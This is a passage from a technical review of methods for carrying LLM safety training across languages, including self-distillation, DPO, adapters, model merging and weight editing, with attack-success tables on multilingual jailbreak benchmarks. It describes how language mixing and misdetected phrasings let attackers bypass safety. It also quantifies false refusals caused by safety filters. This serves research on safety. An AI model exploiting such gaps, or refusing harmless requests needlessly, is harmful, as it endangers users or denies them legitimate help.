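Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to help. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 1.36. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04.

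The weight wₜ makes a token count more when the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability, which often happens where an answer turns towards refusing or helping. Without the weights, the average ASR on MultiJail after training was modestly higher, at 3.3% instead of 2.0% for Llama-3-8B and 11.1% instead of 10.0% for Qwen3-8B.

The table compares self-distillation with DPO on MultiJail. Both methods used requests in the same four languages, but DPO also used a safe and an unsafe answer to each request, in the same language as the request. The figures are averages over ten languages, with invalid answers counted as failures.

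| Model | Original | DPO | Self-distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 14.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 18.7% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Self-distillation beat DPO in all four models, although DPO used more information about what a good answer looks like. General knowledge scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original or improved. The teacher's figures show how safe each model already was when it received the request in English. Much of the students' gain therefore came from an ability the model already had but did not use in other languages, which supports the view that languages share a safety mechanism.

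The method also depends on that ability. Other developers had removed refusals from the models in the RefusEU experiment, so those models would have had little refusal behavior to transfer to other languages. The dominant language doesn't have to be English. Using Chinese instead lowered Qwen3-8B's average ASR to 11.8%, nearly as low as with English.

Llama-3-8B's general knowledge score after training depended heavily on the teacher's instructions. The score was 48.2 with the full instructions, 30.3 without the instruction to reason in English, and 34.6 without the English translation. A developer who uses this method should therefore test general ability after any change to the teacher's prompt.

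Self-distillation takes longer than DPO because the student has to write an answer to every request during training. One pass through the data for Llama-3-8B took 2.1 hours on a single processor, compared with 1.35 hours for DPO. But when Qin and colleagues limited both methods to 30 minutes of training, the average attack success rate was 2.7% after self-distillation and 11.1% after DPO.

### The price in false refusals

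Both methods that use translated requests carry English behaviour over to other languages, which could include a tendency to refuse too often. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a safer teacher may still refuse harmless requests. In principle, adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the safety data would correct this.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta combined harmful requests, borderline requests (harmless ones that are close to being harmful) and ordinary ones, and adjusted the proportions to the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become equally safe. The larger model was also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, so it could reach a low rate of harmful answers with fewer false refusals. A mix that suits a small model may therefore contain more safety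 data than a larger model needs.

A model may need borderline examples in each language, because what sounds threatening differs between languages. An English verb that means both "kill" and "stop" might have a separate translation for each meaning, so a model couldn't learn from the translated example to tell the two meanings apart.

Filters also increase false refusals. Meta measured how Llama 3's behaviour changed when Llama Guard 3 checked both the requests and the answers. Harmful answers fell by 86% in English and 71% in Hindi, but false refusals rose by 102% in English and 62% in Hindi. These are relative changes, so we can't tell from them which language had more false refusals. For example, if the model had wrongly refused 5% of borderline requests in both languages before, the filter would have raised this to 10.1% in English and 8.1% in Hindi.

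False refusals vary widely outside English. Aziz and colleagues' classifier raised the false refusal rate by only about 3 percentage points, while the models in *TukaBench* often refused close to half of the harmless requests. Even a small rise can affect more people than the harmful answers prevented, because harmless requests are much more common. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests in Hindi are harmful and 1,000 are borderline but harmless, and that the model answers 10% of the harmful ones and refuses 5% of the borderline ones. A filter with the effect that Meta measured in Hindi would prevent about 7 harmful answers and cause 31 more false refusals. The filter would be worth using if the 7 answers explained how to make a weapon, but not if they were rude jokes.

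## Shared adapters, language-specific parameters and merged models

Besides training a whole model on mixed data, a developer can store the safety update in adapters, merge separately trained models, or calculate a change to the weights directly, without training the model on refusals. The choice affects which languages the update can help or harm.

### How LoRA stores an update

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary training can change every entry in a matrix W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

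W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.78% as many as W. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the output in only 16 independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. Developers usually multiply BA by a constant, which is the "strength" that Hawkins and colleagues varied in their experiments with harmless data.

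Twelve separate adapters of this size, one per language, have 1,572,864 entries in total, which is 9.4% as many as W and the same number as a single shared adapter of rank 192. A fair test of sharing would have to control for size, because twelve adapters of rank 16 have twelve times the capacity of one shared adapter of that rank.

After training, a developer can permanently add a shared adapter's weight update BA to the original weights W, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Adapters for individual languages have to stay separate from W because the system switches between them.

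### Transfer, interference and language detection

With one shared adapter, every language's examples change the same matrices, B and A. Under the gradient rule, this allows both transfer and interference. In Li and colleagues' study of toxic text, adapters trained only on English made the larger models less toxic across 17 languages. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, an adapter trained on harmless Hindi text made Llama-3.2-1B less safe in English.

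Switching that Hindi adapter off for English requests would have left the system's English answers unchanged, which is the main advantage of separate adapters. But separate adapters would not have prevented the damage that Portuguese training did to Gemma's safety in Portuguese, and English safety examples in an English adapter cannot help anyone who writes in Hindi.

A developer can combine shared and language-specific parameters by first tuning the shared ones for safety and then adding an adapter for each language. The languages share what the model learned in the first stage, and training an adapter later affects only its language.

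Separate adapters also require the system to identify the language of each request. Suppose a Slovak adapter lowers the attack success rate (ASR) in Slovak from 40% to 5%, but the system misidentifies the language of a tenth of Slovak requests and answers those as unsafely as before. The overall ASR is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. An attacker who learns which phrasings the system misidentifies can raise the ASR back to 40% by using only those.

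Requests that mix languages have no single correct adapter. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites evidence from older GPT models that mixing languages in a prompt weakens safety, and notes that many people in Africa mix languages in ordinary conversation. A shared adapter avoids the choice, though it still has to handle such requests safely. Adapters can also be blended. *Incremental Multilingual Text2Cypher with Adapter Combination* (2026), which did not study safety, trained separate English, Spanish and Turkish adapters to turn questions into database queries, then used a small network to decide how much weight to give each adapter. Developers can add new languages to such a system without retraining the whole model.

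### Adapters in machine translation

Bapna, Arivazhagan and Firat (2019), in *Simple, Scalable Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, used an older kind of adapter, a small network inserted after each layer that compresses the layer's output, expands it again and adds the result to the original output. They first used it to adapt an English–French translation model to new kinds of text. On transcribed talks, the adapter raised the BLEU score from 41.3 to 44.6, matching full retraining, while adding less than 0.11% to the model's size. On legal texts, it needed 13.5% extra parameters to reach 63.5, compared with 64.1 for full retraining. The size an adapter needs depends heavily on the task.

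They then used a 103-language dataset on which joint training had lowered quality in high-resource languages. They trained one model on all the data, froze it, and gave each high-resource language pair its own adapters. For most of these pairs, this closed the gap between the joint model and separate models. The low-resource languages kept the benefit of joint training.

In *Language-Family Adapters for Low-Resource Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser (2022) compared one shared adapter with one per language pair and one per language group (Balto-Slavic, Indo-Iranian and Austronesian). They kept the translation model itself fixed and translated from English. The table shows BLEU scores, and its three individual languages come from the larger data set, OPUS-100.

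| | One shared adapter | One per language pair | One per language group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters, relative to the model | 8.4% | 52.2% | 11.9% |
| OPUS-100, average of 16 languages | 18.6 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| TED talks, average of 17 languages | 19.2 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Marathi (27,000 sentence pairs) | 17.8 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Belarusian (67,000) | 11.3 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| Bulgarian (1 million) | 21.6 | 27.8 | 25.4 |

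Marathi and Belarusian, which had little data, gained most from sharing an adapter with related languages. Bulgarian, which had a million pairs, did best with its own adapter. Slovak also had a million pairs but did better with the group adapter, so the amount of data doesn't alone determine which adapter works better.

X-MOD, which Pfeiffer and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each language its own modules from the start of pretraining, alongside parameters that all languages share. Chronopoulou and colleagues cite it as a way to add capacity to a multilingual model. However, when Wang and colleagues gave each language its own feedforward layers, they removed most of the transfer between languages along with most of the interference.

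These results probably understate how well sharing works for safety, because refusals differ less between languages than translations do. Grouping languages by family is also less attractive for safety, because a Slavic adapter would leave out English, which was a better training language for Czech than Polish or Slovak was in the RefusEU experiment.

### One shared adapter or one per language

No published study appears to have compared the ASR of one shared safety adapter with that of separate adapters for each language. The nearest comparison concerns value judgements. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice questions about social values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Their rank-16 adapters covered seven matrices in every layer and had about 42 million parameters, or 0.5% of the model.

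The shared adapter answered 79.6% of questions correctly on average, and the separate ones 77.0%. In Chinese, the two were almost equal (78.5% and 78.8%). In Indonesian, the shared adapter scored 71.5% and the separate one 68.7%. In Sinhala, the scores were 89.0% and 83.4%, but the shared adapter's training data included 85 extra Sinhala questions. Without them, it scored 87.3%, which lowers its overall average to 79.1%.

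Part of the Indonesian difference could also come from data preparation, since showing the answer options in several orders raised the Indonesian score from 68.9% to 71.5%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that sharing helps, but it suggests that sharing doesn't have to do much harm. The correct answers depended on each country's values, so the three languages had less in common than they would in a dataset of refusals.

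Two safety projects used shared adapters without testing a separate adapter for each language. *SEALGuard* (2025) trained a shared adapter to detect unsafe prompts in Southeast Asian languages. *Safety Kernel* (2026) restricted LoRA to neurons that support safety in several languages, and the attack success rate fell in all five languages that were not used to find those neurons.

### How merging works

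A developer can also train separate models and merge them into one that needs no language detection. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models trained from the same starting point stay close together in weight space, so a point between them can also be a good model.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested four methods. Linear merging takes a weighted average of the models' parameters:

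θ_merged = Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ

where θᵢ is the full list of parameters of model i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

TIES starts from each model's changes, δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original model. It discards small changes, then finds the majority sign for each parameter and averages only the changes with that sign:

s = sign(Σᵢ sign(δᵢ))

δ_merged = average of all δᵢ whose sign is s

The paper's formulas use the parameters themselves instead of the changes made by training. Suppose training in French, Spanish and Arabic changes one parameter by +0.06, +0.02 and −0.05. A linear merge with equal weights changes it by +0.01, so the changes mostly cancel out. TIES ignores the Arabic change and averages the other two, which gives +0.04. If the Arabic change was important for refusals in Arabic, the merged model could be less safe in Arabic.

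SLERP merges models along an arc instead of a straight line, normally only two at a time. DARE-TIES randomly drops many of the changes, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then applies TIES.

### Mixing data compared with merging models

The researchers used Aya 23 and the same six languages as *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Their baseline was that study's mix with 15% safety data. They merged a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on ordinary data, both covering all six languages. GPT-4 judged the answers. In the table, "harm" is the reduction in harmful answers compared with the original model, and "quality" is how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to an ordinary request. Higher is better for both.

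| | SFT: harm | SFT: quality | DPO: harm | DPO: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Mix with 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

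SLERP was the only merging method that beat the mix on both measures with both SFT and DPO, though its safety advantage was small. With SFT, the other three merges were less safe than the mix. TIES was the least safe merge with SFT but the safest with DPO. *SafeMERGE* (2025) also found that TIES was inconsistent and sometimes made models more harmful.

With DPO, the model trained only on safety data was safer than every merged model and scored higher on quality than the 15% mix. This complicates the paper's conclusion that merging outperforms mixing, because the mix was not the best alternative to merging, at least on these tests.

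Training Aya 23 on ordinary data alone removed about 40% of its harmful answers. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on harmless data often made models less safe. Aya 23 had less safety to lose because it had no special safety training.

Merging also changed how much each language benefited. With DPO, the mix reduced harmful answers by 68.8% in English and 42.7% in Hindi, while the SLERP merge reduced them by 56.1% and 61.1%. All eight merges in the table left English less safe than the mix did. The average doesn't show this loss in English, which a developer might accept for more equal safety across languages.

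Applying DPO after a SLERP merge reduced harm more than applying it before the merge (61.2% versus 57.8%), but quality was lower (74.0% versus 78.0%).

#### Merging one model per language

In a separate experiment, the researchers used SFT to train one model for each of six languages, with safety data making up 15% of each training set, and merged the models with TIES. Compared with a single model trained on the six-language mix, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6% more and improved quality by up to 3.8%.

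TIES had done badly when it merged an SFT safety model with an SFT model trained on ordinary data. The single-language models had all learned both to refuse harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones, so their parameter changes may have conflicted less.

A merge of only the English, French and Spanish models was about 2% better on safety and 6% better on quality than the merge of all six. The researchers see this as a sign of interference between languages. But they chose these three languages because they are closely related, so the experiment can't separate the effect of merging fewer languages from the effect of merging similar ones. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) found a similar trade-off outside safety. Its multilingual merges performed more evenly across languages, but were usually weaker in each language than a merge made for that language alone.

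#### Why some merges fail

Merging can work very badly when models have to write different languages, as research on translation shows. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for each. The table shows average BLEU scores.

| | Into English | Out of English |
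|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Separate models, each in its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Best merge of the four models | 22.1 | 3.6 |

Merging kept much of the improvement for translation into English, where all the models output the same language, but almost none of it for translation out of English. Merging LoRA adapters was even worse. For translation out of English, the separate adapters averaged 18.0, while the merged ones scored below 0.1.

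When the researchers repeated the test with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, a model trained on all four languages together scored 24.8, matching the separate models. One set of weights could hold all four skills, so a lack of capacity does not explain why merging failed. The best model merged by averaging scored only 20.9, not much above the original model's 19.4.

The separate models used almost the same neurons. Their representations stayed similar until the last layers, where those of models writing different languages diverged sharply. This suggests that merged safety models might keep a shared ability to recognise harmful requests but lose some of their ability to write a refusal in the right language. Aakanksha and colleagues did not report language consistency. Their models probably had less of this problem, because Aya 23 could already write all six languages and safety tuning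 changed it much less than training on millions of translations would.

For translation, Gain and colleagues suggest switching between adapters instead of merging them. The system then has to select, load and store the adapters, and this overhead grows with each added language. Their adapters also took about 1.6 times as long to train as the full models.

### Adding English safety to a model trained on another language

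Adapting a model to a new language may weaken its safety, and merging the adapted model with the original may repair this. *BYOL* (2026) trained Gemma 3 further on Chichewa and Māori and merged the results back into the original. The merged models scored nearly the same as the original on bias and toxicity in English, while the unmerged ones were less safe. Giving the Chichewa model more weight in the merge raised the Chichewa score from 36.9 to a peak of 51.7 but lowered performance in English.

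Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tested safety in the new languages. They trained one copy of a model on about 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary examples in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. To combine the safety copy with a language copy, they measured how much training had changed each layer, relative to the total change in that copy. They took each layer from the copy where this share was larger, and averaged the two versions where the shares were close. Training had generally changed the middle layers most in the safety copy and the first and last layers most in the language copies, though the pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

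The table shows the average share of unsafe answers on MultiJail in the four languages. Each pair of figures comes from two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% / 32.6% | 41.4% / 22.2% |
| Trained on the target language | 53.9% / 37.8% | 51.9% / 32.3% |
| Trained on English safety data | 24.2% / 16.0% | 41.3% / 21.6% |
| Trained on both kinds of data together | 38.7% / 26.0% | 42.7% / 25.8% |
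| Merged layer by layer | 31.4% / 18.7% | 38.1% / 21.5% |

Merging repaired the damage from language training better than mixing the data did. But English safety training alone was safest for Llama. The language training had also brought little benefit, and it left Llama's average scores on general knowledge and mathematics below the original model's. On these tests, a developer would have done better to skip the language training and add English safety data to the original model.

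English safety training barely changed Qwen's averages. Gemma judged about three quarters of Qwen's Swahili answers unsafe whatever the researchers did. The judges are least reliable in Swahili, where they agreed with human labels on only 64% and 70% of the answers checked. Gemma judged 55.9% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard judged 14.7% unsafe.

### Calculating a change to the weights

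*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* replaces training with a single calculation. The method finds the neurons that respond much more to harmful requests than to harmless ones, then changes the weights leading into them so that a harmful request in a language such as Bengali activates them as strongly as its English version does.

Write W for the weights leading into the safety neurons in one layer and E for the edit. X_h contains the layer's inputs for harmful requests in other languages, and X_s its inputs for harmless requests. Y contains the responses of the safety neurons to the English versions, so the missing response is D = Y − X_hW. The best edit minimises

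‖X_hE − D‖² + γ‖X_sE‖² + λ‖E‖²

The first term is small when the edit supplies the missing response, the second when it leaves harmless requests alone, and the third when the edit itself is small. The constants γ and λ set their relative importance. This treats each neuron's response as linear, which makes an exact solution possible:

E = Q⁻¹X_hᵀD, where Q = X_hᵀX_h + γX_sᵀX_s + λI

With one weight, a harmful input of 2, a harmless input of 1, a missing response of 3 and γ = λ = 1, Q is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the edit is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. The edit raises the response to the harmful request by 2 of the missing 3 and the response to the harmless one by 1. Raising γ to 7 halves both increases. With thousands of weights, the trade-off is milder because the edit can use directions that are common in harmful requests and rare in harmless ones.

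The method also limits the edit to rank r. It factors Q as RᵀR, keeps only the r largest singular values of RE, and multiplies the result by R⁻¹. This gives the best edit of that rank.

The researchers tested models on 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. The table shows the overall ASR, calculated from the published counts. MPO is the preference method that made Llama-3.2-1B less safe in Hebrew.

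| Model | Original | Weight edit | MPO | MPO and weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The edit beat MPO in the two Llama models and did slightly worse in the Qwen models. Combining the edit with MPO worked best in all four. But harmful answers in Hebrew rose after the edit, from 109 to 115 in the smaller Llama and from 39 to 46 in the larger one, and Bengali remained the least safe language in all four models.

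Scores for mathematics and general knowledge usually changed little, but the protection for harmless behaviour was sensitive to the choice of constraints. In one variant, Llama-3.2-1B's ASR rose to 68.6% and its mathematics score fell almost to zero.

A rank-4 edit worked about as well as a rank-512 edit. If trained safety updates are similarly simple, a small shared adapter should have enough capacity for several languages, and any interference would more likely come from conflicting examples than from limited capacity. This is indirect evidence, because the edit affected only safety neurons and the rank test used one small model.

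#### Soteria

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) edit different parameters for each language. They look for the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that matter for simple tasks in that language, such as naming a country's capital. To test each head, they give the model a prompt with shuffled example answers, restore that head's usual activity, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

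They then train a copy of the model to give harmful answers. The difference between this copy and the original is a "harm vector", H. In the selected heads only, they subtract a multiple of it:

θ_safe = θ − λH

This changes about 3% of the parameters. General knowledge scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original. Selecting the heads requires task data in every language, and the system must identify the language to use the right edit.

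The researchers also made a universal version that edits only the heads that are important in at least three quarters of their 12 languages. On MultiJail, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 43% to 26% in English and from 52% to 22% in Tamil, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. On a second test, it made Phi-3.5 less safe in five languages. The largest rise was in Thai, from 5% to 16%.

For Llama on MultiJail, the universal edit left an average ASR of 19% in five high-resource languages, and the language-specific edits left roughly 15–20%. This is the closest available safety comparison between shared and separate parameters, and it shows no clear advantage for either. However, it compares edits rather than trained adapters, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how unsafe the original models were.

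### The options compared

The ratings below combine the experiments on safety with inferences from translation where safety results are missing. "Evidence" refers only to safety across languages.

| Option | Data needed | Expected transfer | Risk of interference | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the whole model on mixed data | Safety examples in several languages, or English alone as a start | High between well-represented languages | Moderate, higher in small models | One large training run | Strongest, though results vary by model |
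| One shared adapter | The same | High | Moderate | One smaller run and no switching | Moderate, with no test against separate adapters |
| One adapter per language | Safety examples in every language | None between adapters | Very low if language detection works | One run per language, plus detection and switching | Very weak |
| One adapter per language family | Safety examples for every family | Within the family | Within the family | Between the two options above | None, only translation results |
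| Language modules from the start of pretraining | Text in every language, plus safety data | Depends on what stays shared | Low | Very high, because it means training a new model | None |
| Merge single-language models | Safety and ordinary examples in every language | Moderate | Moderate, possibly higher with more languages | One run per language, then no extra running cost | Limited to one 8-billion-parameter model |
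| Merge an English safety model with a language model | English safety examples and ordinary examples in the target language | Good in Llama, slight in Qwen | Moderate | Two runs and a merge | Limited, with unreliable judges in Swahili |
| Sparse weight editing | Translated harmful and harmless requests, without answers | Good in most tested languages | Moderate, with losses in Hebrew | Very low | Limited to one study of models up to 7 billion parameters |
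| Soteria, separate edits | Harmful answers and simple tasks in every language | Limited to heads that languages share | Low if language detection works | Low for the edit, plus detection and switching | Limited to one study |
| Soteria, universal edit | The same | Good in most tested languages | Moderate, with losses in Phi-3.5 | Low, with no switching | Limited to one study |
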